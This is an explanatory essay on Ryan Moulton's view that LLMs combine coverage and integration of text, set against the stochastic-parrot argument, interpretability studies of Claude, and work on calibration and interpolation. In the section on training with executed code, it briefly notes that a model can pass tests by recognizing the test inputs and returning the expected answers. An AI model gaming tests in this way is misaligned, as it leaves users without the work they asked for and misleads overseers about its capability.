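# Ryan Moulton on whether large language models understand

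## Ryan Moulton and the dispute over language models

Ryan Moulton is a software engineer who has worked on Google Search and writes essays about machine learning. He joined Google in 2006, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Engineer Defends SEO On Hacker News* (2013). By May 2025, he had worked on its ranking algorithms, which order search results, for more than 18 years, the site reported. "I'm aware of everything that controls how web pages are ranked," he wrote in a 2019 discussion on the forum Hacker News, which Search Engine Roundtable quoted. His profile there, under the name moultano, describes his job as "trying to make your search results not suck". He keeps a blog, Ryan Moulton's Articles, and posts on X and Bluesky.

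He has also argued for years about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People tend to describe these systems as either shuffling words or thinking. Moulton calls these the minimalist and maximalist claims, and he holds that they are "simultaneously true, and not in conflict with one another". The quotation comes from his summary of *The Many Ways that Digital Minds Can Know*, an essay he wrote after repeatedly having to rebuild the same arguments from scratch in disputes. The summary, which he posted on the discussion site The Motte, is the most direct statement of his view. In a technical essay, *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't*, he explains why bigger networks tend to do better, and warns that he is "not an expert". The rest of the record is short posts, and together these sources support a few definite claims about his views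 but not a theory of mind. The X posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025 don't show what he thinks of LLMs, because they concern search quality and the antitrust cases against Google.

### How an LLM is made

An LLM works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) define a language model by its training task, which is to predict how likely a token is given the text before it or around it. Chat models use the text before it. At each position in a training passage, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then looks up which token came next in the passage, so nobody has to label the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about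 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The software then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process on more text.

This method works with larger models and more training text. Google's BERT, released in 2018, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes in 2021. To produce text with a GPT-type model, software draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

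This first step produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a small one, GPT-2, on a laptop for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Given the words "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with an invented politician who resigned under fire. On the web, a fragment like that is usually followed by more prose about the person and rarely by a name.

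The second step is training by feedback. Engineers first show the model examples of people following instructions. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the engineers use its score as a reward, adjusting the LLM to make high-scoring answers more probable. Another form of reinforcement learning uses software checks instead of human judgments. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known result, or at a program that must pass a set of tests. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, even if they are unlike anything a person has written.

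A base model outputs a probability for each possible next token, estimating how a passage of human text would continue. After feedback training, the model still outputs a probability for each token, but the probabilities are shifted toward tokens that lead to a rewarded answer. "Next-token predictor" can refer to the output format, which stays the same, or to the estimate of human text, which changes. A fair amount of the argument about LLMs comes from people using the phrase in both senses.

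### The stochastic parrot

The best-known minimalist claim comes from a paper by Bender and colleagues that was mostly about the energy large models consume, the biases in text scraped from the web, and datasets too big for anyone to document. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means involving chance. They meant that the system has only word forms, not that it recites whole sentences.

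They supported this with both evidence and theory. BERT and similar models had posted record scores on tests of language understanding. Other researchers then altered the test items to remove spurious cues, accidental patterns that give away the right answer, and found that the models relied on those cues. The theory, from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, is that language pairs form with meaning, while training text contains only form. The 2021 paper adds an account of the reader. People in conversation share common ground, know that they share it, and model each other's minds. They read in the same way, building up a picture of the writer. On this account, there is no such person behind an LLM's text, so the reader creates the coherence they find in it.

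The cue experiments are less durable support than the argument from communicative intent, because they tested particular models and the next model may pass where the last one failed. The argument from communicative intent doesn't depend on test scores and would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake. That makes it hard to refute, but also of very little use for predicting what such a model will be able to do.

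Bender and colleagues mainly concluded that fluent text is dangerous when no speaker is accountable for it. They warned that models would repeat and amplify the prejudices in their data, and that extremists could easily fill a message board with imaginary sympathizers. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. They also thought researchers were wasting effort by using systems that could not understand to beat tests of understanding, and they urged developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

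Most of these warnings do not depend on the parrot comparison. A model that understood every word could still pick up a slur or mistranslate a greeting, and a reader would still have nobody to hold responsible. The paper itself proposes accountability as a test, in a footnote about language models inside larger systems that steer their style or topic. It argues that such steering is not communicative intent, and that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

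In a 2026 blog post, Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, made a distinction that the footnote had not. She distinguished language models from AI systems built around them, and said that such systems are not stochastic parrots. A chat assistant that searches the web and runs its own code would be one such system. This concedes a lot, since most people who use AI are using a system of some kind. It also leaves unclear what to call a model that has been through feedback training but has no search engine or other tools attached. Mitchell still defended the phrase as a guard against assuming that human-like output comes from a human-like process.

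### Two arguments against the phrase

Piper's article is about that trained model. It answers Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they write by making statistically informed guesses about the next word. Piper replies that this describes a base model, which the parrot phrase was coined for, but not the products that readers of The Atlantic have used. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter" to the question about 1880, GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of the story and went on to the sons of a Mrs. Taylor. Claude wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes and, when she asked for a critique, found fault with the poem's meter. She also points out that an LLM can produce deliberately unlikely text on request. This suggests that the model can use its ability to predict text to write either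 likely or unlikely text. She describes LLMs as machines for interpreting text and finding the response that their creators would most approve of.

Her other argument is based on Claude's performance. While she worked on the article, Claude was modifying the video game Pathfinder: Wrath of the Righteous for her. When the game crashed, she told Claude there was a screenshot on her desktop, and it found the file, read the error message and fixed the problem. She says that for most tasks on a computer, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to ask what a very smart and motivated person would do.

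The game is decent evidence of usefulness. The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 is tiny by later standards as well as untrained in following instructions, and Piper admits that it is a very weak predictor. Bender and colleagues reproduce a counterexample in which researchers gave GPT-3, then a base model, an opening about the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and it kept up a question-and-answer format, including a long biography of the group's leader. So a bigger base model with a suitable prompt could already produce some of the behavior that Piper credits to later training. A commenter under the article in The Argument went further, arguing that LLMs predict tokens at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution, and that almost all the information is in the base model. The commenter is right about the output format and may well be right about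 where the facts are stored, but "only" understates the importance of that shift, which is the whole difference between a response that makes up a politician and one that answers the question.

Scott Alexander replied to these commenters in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, with an argument that does not depend on feedback training. He grants that prediction shaped the model but denies that this explains how the model works. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, yet a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. A child may learn addition partly because it lets them predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but they have still learned addition.

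His best evidence is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. A separate internal dimension for each count would take about a hundred dimensions, and a single dimension that rises with the count would be too coarse. As Alexander explains it, in what he calls a half-hearted attempt, the network instead places the counts along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares one number with another by rotating the curves. This method developed through training on prediction, without anyone designing it.

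That refutes "haphazardly", at least for this task. It is much weaker evidence against "without any reference to meaning", because the counting would work equally well on a line of nonsense. The parallel with the brain also leaves the question of meaning open, since sense data come from the world, whereas tokens come mostly from what people have written about it. Alexander leaves the objections based on that difference for a later piece. He also uses more neuroscience than his argument requires, because a training task can reward a result without fixing the means, even if predictive coding turns out to be a poor theory of the brain.

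### Four questions in one word

So far the two sides have often been answering different questions. "Understanding" runs at least four of them together.

One question, about meaning, is whether a model's words refer to anything, and whether they could do so without a speaker who intends something by them. The argument from communicative intent addresses this question, which no test score settles. A second, about novelty, is whether a model can produce more than recombinations of its training data. The phrase "stitching together" suggests that it cannot. Piper's poem is slight evidence that it can, since few if any web pages follow a history question with a demand for iambic pentameter, though one may reasonably call the poem a recombination too. A third, about competence, is whether the model does a task correctly and continues to do so when the wording changes. The experiments with spurious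 cues and the repaired video game both bear on this question. A fourth, about consciousness, is whether the system has any experience at all.

Competence, feeling and meaning don't always occur together. A pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. A live parrot presumably feels something, but it means nothing by "good morning". Piper complains, with some justice, about critics who define intelligence as consciousness and then argue from token prediction, which is a different subject. Alexander leaves open whether Claude is conscious.

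Moulton's position is about meaning, novelty and competence. When he writes of "a mind made out of text", he describes that mind by how much text it has absorbed and how far it has unified that text into one model. A system could have a great deal of both without experiencing anything, so the phrase need not be a claim about inner life, though it may sound like one.

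## Moulton's answer: coverage and integration

Moulton announced *The Many Ways that Digital Minds Can Know* on The Motte, probably in the first week of July 2023, since the site numbers his post between the *Culture War Roundup* posts for the weeks of July 3 and July 10. In his summary there, he defines two ways in which a mind made out of text can vary. Coverage is how much text it has absorbed, and integration is how far it has unified that text into a coherent model.

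Moulton places a search engine at high coverage and low integration, an individual person at low coverage and high integration, and LLMs between the two. Most important, he says, each position is useful for different kinds of tasks.

It is easy to underestimate how much more text a language model covers than a person does. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for three hours a day gets through about a billion words in sixty years. BERT's training text came to roughly three billion, and GPT-3's was more than thirty times as large as BERT's. As for integration, a search engine can index two pages that contradict each other without detecting the conflict, while a person who reads both will often notice it.

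In his summary, Moulton asserts that the minimalist and maximalist claims are both true without giving an argument, but where he places LLMs suggests that each side is making a fair comparison. Minimalists compare an LLM with a person, and it looks poorly unified. It may answer a question differently when the wording changes, as one would expect from something that stitches phrases together. To maximalists, who compare it with a search engine, it looks like a thinker because it answers questions that no page answers.

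This works only if both sides give something up. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 makes a typical minimalist claim, calling LLMs "nothing more than statistical models" of how word forms are distributed in text. A statistical model of word forms could have any amount of integration, since unifying the text may be a good way to predict it. But if "nothing more than" means that the system has no coherent model of anything, the claim conflicts with Moulton's, and no choice of axes will reconcile them. The newsletter's practical conclusion, that chatbots are bad technology for finding information, is easier to reconcile with Moulton's view, since he can hold that LLMs are useful and still prefer a search engine for tracking down a source.

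### A question that needs two documents

The following example is not Moulton's. Suppose a town newsletter mentions that the architect of the local library died in March 1931, and an engineering journal records that a nearby bridge opened in June 1932. Someone who asks whether the library's architect lived to see the bridge open won't find the answer in either document alone.

A traditional search engine looks for pages that match the question. A good one might pick both documents out of a vast number of pages and put them on the first page of results, but the user still has to read them and compare the dates. Most people, however well read, have never seen either document and can't answer. A local historian who has read both can answer at once, and might have noticed the sad timing while reading the second, before anybody asked.

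An LLM trained on both documents can still fail in at least two ways. It may not have learned a fact that appeared only once in the training text well enough to recall it, which is a failure of coverage. Or it may give each date correctly when asked for it alone but get the combined question wrong, which is a failure of integration. To tell these apart, one can ask for the two dates separately and then ask the combined question. One can also paste both documents into the prompt. A model that succeeds with the documents and fails without them can compare dates, so the problem lies in what it retained from training.

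This suggests measuring integration roughly by how often the model answers the combined question correctly, counting only questions for which it can supply both facts. Moulton's summary doesn't provide such a measure. A search engine that returns documents would score zero, since it never combines anything. The historian would score close to 100%, but on very few questions.

### Two axes or one spectrum

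Moulton names two axes and then calls them "that spectrum". Two axes allow any combination of coverage and integration, while a spectrum from search engine to person is a single line on which more coverage always means less integration.

His definitions don't require that trade-off. People have low coverage because reading takes time, and a person who could read a thousand times faster would not obviously become less coherent. Search engines have low integration because their engineers keep documents separate, so that the engine can show who wrote what and drop a page when its owner takes it down. The spectrum also leaves out the combination of low coverage and low integration, which describes a phrase book, since it contains little text and nothing unifies it.

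An LLM with a search tool gets partway to the opposite corner, where coverage and integration are both high. It can fetch the newsletter and the journal, read them together and answer the question about the architect. But it unifies only the documents it fetched for that question, so it would not make the historian's unprompted discovery unless something led it to look.

The axes may still affect each other. More text brings more disagreements to reconcile, but also more restatements of the same fact in different words, which should help a model separate the fact from the wording. It seems best to treat the spectrum as a description of Moulton's three examples and the plane as the scheme, because the spectrum can't represent a new model that both knows more than its predecessor and contradicts itself less.

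### The reversal curse

Soon after Moulton's essay, *The Reversal Curse* (Lukas Berglund and colleagues, 2023) reported a failure of integration. The researchers trained models further on invented facts, such as that a man named Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called "Abyssal Melodies". The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. They had learned the sentence in only one direction, so a person would say they had missed the fact.

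The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Coverage could explain part of this gap, because far more text starts from Tom Cruise than from his mother. It can't explain the results for the invented facts, because the researchers controlled all the text about them.

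The models could reverse a sentence about a person when it was in the prompt, but training had not applied that skill to the text they absorbed. These results come from 2023 models and don't show how often 2026 models fail. A model that reasons at length before answering can also work around the problem by listing likely celebrities and checking who each one's mother is, which uses the direction it knows. That would raise its score without unifying its stored knowledge, so the score is a poor measure of integration as Moulton defined it.

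People have a milder form of the same problem. Many language students can recognize a foreign word but can't produce it when they need it. Moulton puts a person at the high end of integration, but this is best read as a comparison with the other two systems.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model connected two facts or remembered the whole answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) investigates the difference by editing the network while it runs. Moulton has linked to the study, but that doesn't show what he concluded from it.

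An LLM passes a vector, a long list of numbers, through a series of layers that each add to it. The researchers looked for directions in this vector that correspond to words the model is in a position to output. At each layer, they calculated how a small change to the vector would alter the network's final state, both at that point in the text and later on, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. They combined this average with the matrix that the network already uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. This gives one direction per token, and adding more of that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token at some point.

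The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. The method averages across prompts because any single prompt mixes a general readiness to say "spider" with the role spiders play in that prompt. Usually no more than 25 of these directions are strongly active at once, and the researchers use the name J-space for the set of states that can be built from so few.

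The method also allows swaps. The researchers measure how much of the "spider" direction and the "ant" direction a vector contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The new vector is h + V(σ(c) − c), where h is the old vector, V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts and σ exchanges them.

They gave Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, which is 8, but the lens showed it partway through the network. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, Claude answered 6. A model that had only stored the question with its answer would still have output 8. Hugging Face's *J-Space* uses the same question to explain two-hop reasoning, in which a model has to recall one fact to look up another.

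The spider question has a weakness as a test of Moulton's integration, because almost any page about spiders mentions both webs and legs, so the model didn't need to unify separate documents. The result after the swap is stronger evidence, because the 6 had to come from what the model had learned about ants, which the question doesn't mention.

A second experiment bears more directly on whether Claude has one model of a thing or many separate pieces of information about it. The researchers asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time made the same edit inside the model, replacing "France" with "China". Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer. It changed all four, so the four lookups draw on a shared representation.

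Editing a network anywhere might change its answers, so the paper includes a control. The researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split their vector for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and scaled the two to the same strength. The J-space part, which accounts for only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar pattern for multi-step reasoning in *No Space Like J-Space*. Swaps inside the J-space flip answers, he writes, while components outside it usually have no effect.

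The researchers also deleted the active contents of the J-space at every point in the text. Claude still spoke fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. But its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summarizing than a much smaller, intact model. This is good evidence that coverage and integration are separate, because the model had absorbed exactly as much text as before but had lost much of its ability to put the pieces together.

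Another swap shows how uneven the integration is. Researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude said the language was French when asked, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote good Spanish. So the practiced skill of writing Spanish doesn't depend on the concept Claude uses to talk about Spanish.

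This gives Moulton's claim a more literal reading than his summary does. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in the network. Someone who studied the rest would find much fluent, automatic text production and might well choose the minimalist description, while someone who studied the J-space would find concepts that many processes share. Both would be describing the same model, and an average "degree" of integration would obscure both findings.

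The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic says it captures the true workspace only approximately. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Reflectivity and calibration

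A commenter on Moulton's post on The Motte proposed a third dimension, reflectivity, meaning how much a system knows about its own operation. The commenter thought a search engine has a little of it when it displays a notice that it is down or counts its own results. The commenter suspected that LLMs make things up because they lack it: "they may be confident or uncertain, but they cannot condition on their confidence."

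Another commenter blamed feedback training. According to this commenter, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated, so that when it was 80% confident it was right about 80% of the time. After training on human ratings, the commenter said, the model would act certain when it was right 70% of the time and claim it couldn't answer when it had a 30% chance of being right. The commenter had heard that raters prefer a confident mistake to a hedge. This account gets one detail wrong, because OpenAI measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, not by asking it how sure it was. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still describe its confidence badly.

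A third commenter asked how anyone could train for uncertainty, since how sure the model should be depends on what it has learned by that point, and no training document records that. A base model can learn this from the penalty described earlier. Suppose that in some kind of passage one token comes next 80% of the time and another 20%. A model that gives the first token a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of about 0.50. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average of about 0.93, because it is penalized heavily when the other token appears. Training therefore pushes the model toward probabilities that match the frequencies, without anyone having to label its uncertainty. The model becomes calibrated about text, which coincides with calibration about the truth only where the text tends to be right, as in an exam with an answer key.

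Feedback training can change the incentive. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining to answer scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If raters don't notice mistakes, c is zero, and even a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth making. A model trained with c = 0 could estimate its own uncertainty precisely and still guess, so frequent guessing is weak evidence that a model lacks reflectivity.

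The commenters also discussed whether a model contains better information than it gives. One quoted a study that tested LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There was a 40% difference in accuracy between the model's own answers and those chosen by a classifier that read its internal activations, with the classifier ahead. The researchers then found attention heads, parts of the network that move information between positions in the text, whose activity tracked truthfulness. Shifting that activity in the truthful direction as the model wrote improved its score. The classifier had learned from labeled answers, which may explain some of the 40% difference but less easily explains the improvement from shifting the activity.

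Newer experiments by Anthropic add evidence that models have some access to their own states. The researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its network and asked what it noticed. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while Claude read the question, it reported a thought about lightning. Across many concepts, it named the right one in most trials. In another experiment, they told Claude to ignore a subject. The subject then appeared in the J-space more than when they hadn't mentioned it, but less than when they told Claude to concentrate on it. These experiments didn't test whether Claude knows when it is about to be wrong, which is the ability the first commenter wanted.

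The third commenter's remark is a good reason to keep reflectivity separate from integration, though one could define it as unifying a system's knowledge about itself with everything else it knows. A model can be trained on every paper about neural networks and unify them perfectly, but nothing in its training text will state whether it remembers the year a particular bridge opened.

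## Meaning without a reader, and learning beyond the data

In 2026 Moulton commented briefly on two minimalist claims. He disagrees with the first, that generated text has only the meaning a reader gives it. The second is that LLMs only interpolate between things they have seen. He objected to a popular rebuttal of that claim, but this doesn't commit him to the claim itself.

### The octopus

The claim about readers draws most on *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The parrot paper's argument that training text contains only form is based on it. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, *Climbing towards NLU* followed a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won an award at a leading computational linguistics conference.

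Bender (2023) repeats the definitions in *ChatGP-why*, a set of slides for a talk. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. It is written M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent behind it. Another relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional, or standing, meanings. The standing meaning of "it's cold in here" is about temperature, but the speaker's intent may be to get someone to close a window. To understand an expression is to recover i from e and the context.

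In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It can't see the islands and starts with no English, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. When A describes a homemade coconut catapult, O can get by with "Cool idea! Great job!" But when a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks for help, O can't say anything useful, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything. In Bender's slides, GPT-2 responds to A's request with "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!"

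Bender concludes that O's earlier messages made sense only because A, an active listener, could make sense of them. She also cites evidence that children don't learn a language from television or radio alone, and that they learn words faster when they and a caregiver attend to the same thing. In a later version of the thought experiment, a person has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, with every document containing pictures or non-Thai text removed. Bender argues that the person could learn Thai there only by bringing in outside information, for example by finding a translation of a book they already know well.

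In the bear story, O fails partly because it knows only what two people happened to tell each other. LLMs have been trained on a great deal of text about bear attacks, and current ones give sensible advice about them. This removes the failure that made the story persuasive and leaves the argument from definitions, under which even good advice would mean nothing to a system that had learned from form alone. The children and the Thai library are weaker evidence about LLMs because both concern human learners, and a person can't read every sentence in a library and adjust billions of parameters after each one.

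### Programs that run unread

Bender and Koller applied the same reasoning to programs. They imagined a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but given no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs. They argued that nobody should expect this model to work out what a program will output, because the text of a program doesn't contain what happens when it runs. However, some of the code on GitHub consists of unit tests, which state what another piece of code should return for a given input. They conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They counted this as partial grounding, a link to something beyond form.

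Around October 2026, Moulton objected that mathematics and code have effects with no human observer. To take an example that isn't his, suppose an LLM writes a script to delete duplicate photos, and a computer runs it without anyone reading it. If the script deletes the duplicates and keeps the originals, a generous reader can't be the reason it worked. Nonsense that looked like code might have fooled a person, but the computer would have stopped with an error.

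One reply is that causing something is different from meaning it. A cat walking across a keyboard can delete a photo without meaning anything by it. This is correct, and the part of Bender and Koller's account that concerns intent still stands, since a working script doesn't show that the model intended to communicate anything. But the cat deletes the right photo only by luck. If the user asks the LLM to keep the newest copy instead of the oldest, the relevant line of the script changes to match. The listener's habit of finding sense in things can't explain that match, because no listener is involved when the script runs.

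People did define the programming language and the proof checker, the software that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. A less-than sign makes a computer compare two numbers because engineers decided that it should. This shows that the script's meaning depends on people, but not that it depends on a reader. English words also get their standing meanings by convention, and every speaker relies on conventions that other people established. In Bender's notation, the script has a standing meaning s whether or not anyone reads it, though it may lack the intent i.

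A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person also has to judge whether the statement captures the theorem mathematicians had in mind. For example, a checker would accept a valid proof of a statement whose definition of a prime number accidentally includes 1.

Moulton's objection therefore works against the claim about readers when the text is in a formal language, but it is much weaker for a letter of condolence, which has no effect until somebody reads it.

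### What running the code adds

The Java example depends on withholding the compiler, but companies that train LLMs now supply one for the reinforcement learning with software checks described earlier. Engineers built the equipment that runs the tests, which meets the condition in Bender and Koller's concession. The model also gets results for its own attempts, so its situation is a little closer to that of a child trying out words on a caregiver than to that of someone reading in the Thai library.

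Training a model on code that is run and tested may supply most of the meaning code has, because a program's text refers to what the computer does with it. This training also connects some English words to something other than more words. The request "sort these names in reverse order, ignoring capitals" comes with tests, and a model that treats "reverse" as "random" will fail them. Words for number, order and sameness can gain meaning this way, but a word like "bear" doesn't get it from this kind of training.

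Checked proofs are harder to classify. A proof checker manipulates symbols by rules, so one could argue that it gives the model only more form. Whether the model learns about numbers or only about the rules for writing about them depends on whether mathematics has a subject beyond its rules. Philosophers haven't settled that for human mathematicians either. The new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are correct on either view.

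A model can also pass tests by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, without doing what the user wanted. So training on executed code connects text with effects more reliably than with anyone's intent. Still, a model trained this way no longer learns only from form, as the systems in Bender and Koller's argument do.

### Interpolation in the geometric sense

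In February 2024 François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep learning library and then a Google researcher, wrote that LLMs are "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and "work via memorization and interpolation". Simon Willison (2024) reproduced the post on his blog. Chollet rejected both the view that LLMs reason like people and the view that they are useless. He thought they could be extremely useful for automating known tasks that resemble the training data, but not for tasks that require adapting to something new.

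Interpolation also has an exact meaning. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses it to test a common belief about neural networks. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside or on the edge of the convex hull of the training points, and as extrapolation otherwise. For nails in a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, it contains every point of the form w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where the x's are training points and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1.

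The amount of data needed to interpolate grows very fast with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if it is smaller. The theorem is exact only in the limit, but as a rough guide, interpolation takes about 11 trillion points at d = 100 and about 6 × 10²⁷ at d = 200. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each a dimension, and the researchers had 50,000 pictures for training.

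The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The outer 1% of the radius contains 2% of a disc's area but 63% of a ball's volume in 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this fact to argue that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation, even when the new data come from the same source as the old. In a footnote, the authors write that they were surprised to find no existing definition of "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in the machine learning literature.

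Images have more structure than random points in a ball, so they may lie on a simpler surface where interpolation is easier. Balestriero and colleagues tested this idea with artificial data from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. Even for this curve, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the whole curve. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, adding more dimensions around it didn't change the number of samples needed.

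They then cropped or shrank images from MNIST and two collections of photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet, to vary the number of pixels. As the number of pixels grew, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially, and it was negligible well before the images reached full size. A network might interpolate in its internal representation instead of in the pixels, so the researchers repeated the count inside ResNet18, an image network that represents each picture with 512 numbers. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test pictures were inside the hull. With 20 the figure was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

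Image classifiers that work well are therefore extrapolating almost all the time, and whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor predictor of how well they will do. Balestriero and colleagues called for better geometric definitions.

### The sense people intend

Moulton commented in May 2026 that the paper addresses the technical sense of "interpolation" but not what people mean when they apply the word to LLMs. An example that is not his shows why he is right. If a thousand points are evenly spaced on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon whose sides cut slightly inside the circle. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbors, is therefore outside the hull and counts as extrapolation. But it is outside by only about five millionths of the radius, and most people would say that a system that handles it has filled in a gap.

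So it matters how far outside the hull a point lies and in what direction. For image classification, *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images lie outside the training hull, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". Extrapolation may also lose less accuracy in high dimensions than one would expect. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain well-behaved functions of infinitely many variables, the error outside the data shrinks as a power of the size of the approximation, though possibly a lower power than inside. With one variable, the error inside shrinks exponentially, but stable extrapolation requires giving up that speed. The high-dimensional result depends on strict conditions that nobody has shown language to meet.

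People who say an LLM only interpolates usually mean that it can recombine familiar material but can't cope with a new kind of problem. Checking whether inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data can't show whether that claim is true.

### Distances and dead ends

Moulton's own writing about high-dimensional geometry, *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't* (October 2020), is about why training finds good parameters in large networks, not about understanding.

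Moulton writes that in high dimensions "distance is a statistical concept". If two vectors each consist of d independent standard normal numbers, the squared difference in one coordinate averages 2, with a variance of 8. The squared distance is the sum of d such differences, so it has a mean of 2d, a standard deviation of √(8d), and a relative spread of √(8d)/(2d) = √(2/d). This spread is 100% at d = 2, where some pairs are much closer than others, and falls to 1.4% at d = 10,000, where nearly all pairs are about equally far apart.

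Moulton infers from this that there are no bad places to start training, and that "You can get to anywhere with a short jump from anywhere else." The second claim is too strong. At d = 10,000 the typical distance between two such vectors is about 141, while each is only about 100 from the origin. Equal distances show that no random start is much worse placed than another, but not that any of them is near a good set of parameters. That would require an enormous number of good sets. Moulton assumes that there are lots of them, distributed roughly like the starting points, and he considers the assumption mild.

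His other argument is that training doesn't get stuck in local optima, places where any small change to the parameters increases the penalty. There, the slope must be zero in every direction and no direction can curve downward. "In other words, you need to be surrounded by walls," he writes, and GPT-3 has 175 billion directions that could lead out. If each direction at a flat spot independently had a 50% chance of curving upward, ten directions would all curve upward about once in a thousand times, and a hundred directions about once in 10³⁰.

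The argument is weak where it treats the curvatures as independent, because a single penalty function determines them all and they may be related. In *LDL 2 nonconvex optimization*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar claim, a critic pointed out that one can take any function, add a variable and multiply by a wave in that variable. Each repetition multiplies the number of local optima, so the number grows exponentially with dimension. The claim's defender replied that it was meant for the problems people actually use deep learning for. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on facts about those problems as well as on the number of dimensions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also moves downhill rather than landing on flat spots at random, so it is more likely than chance to end up where most directions curve upward.

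Moulton also doubts that large models have an optimum under the usual penalty. A network would need infinite internal scores to give a token a probability of exactly 1, so if the text always determines the next token, the network's settings can always be improved slightly. But where the next token varies, the best probabilities are below 1, as in the earlier calibration example, and the network can reach them.

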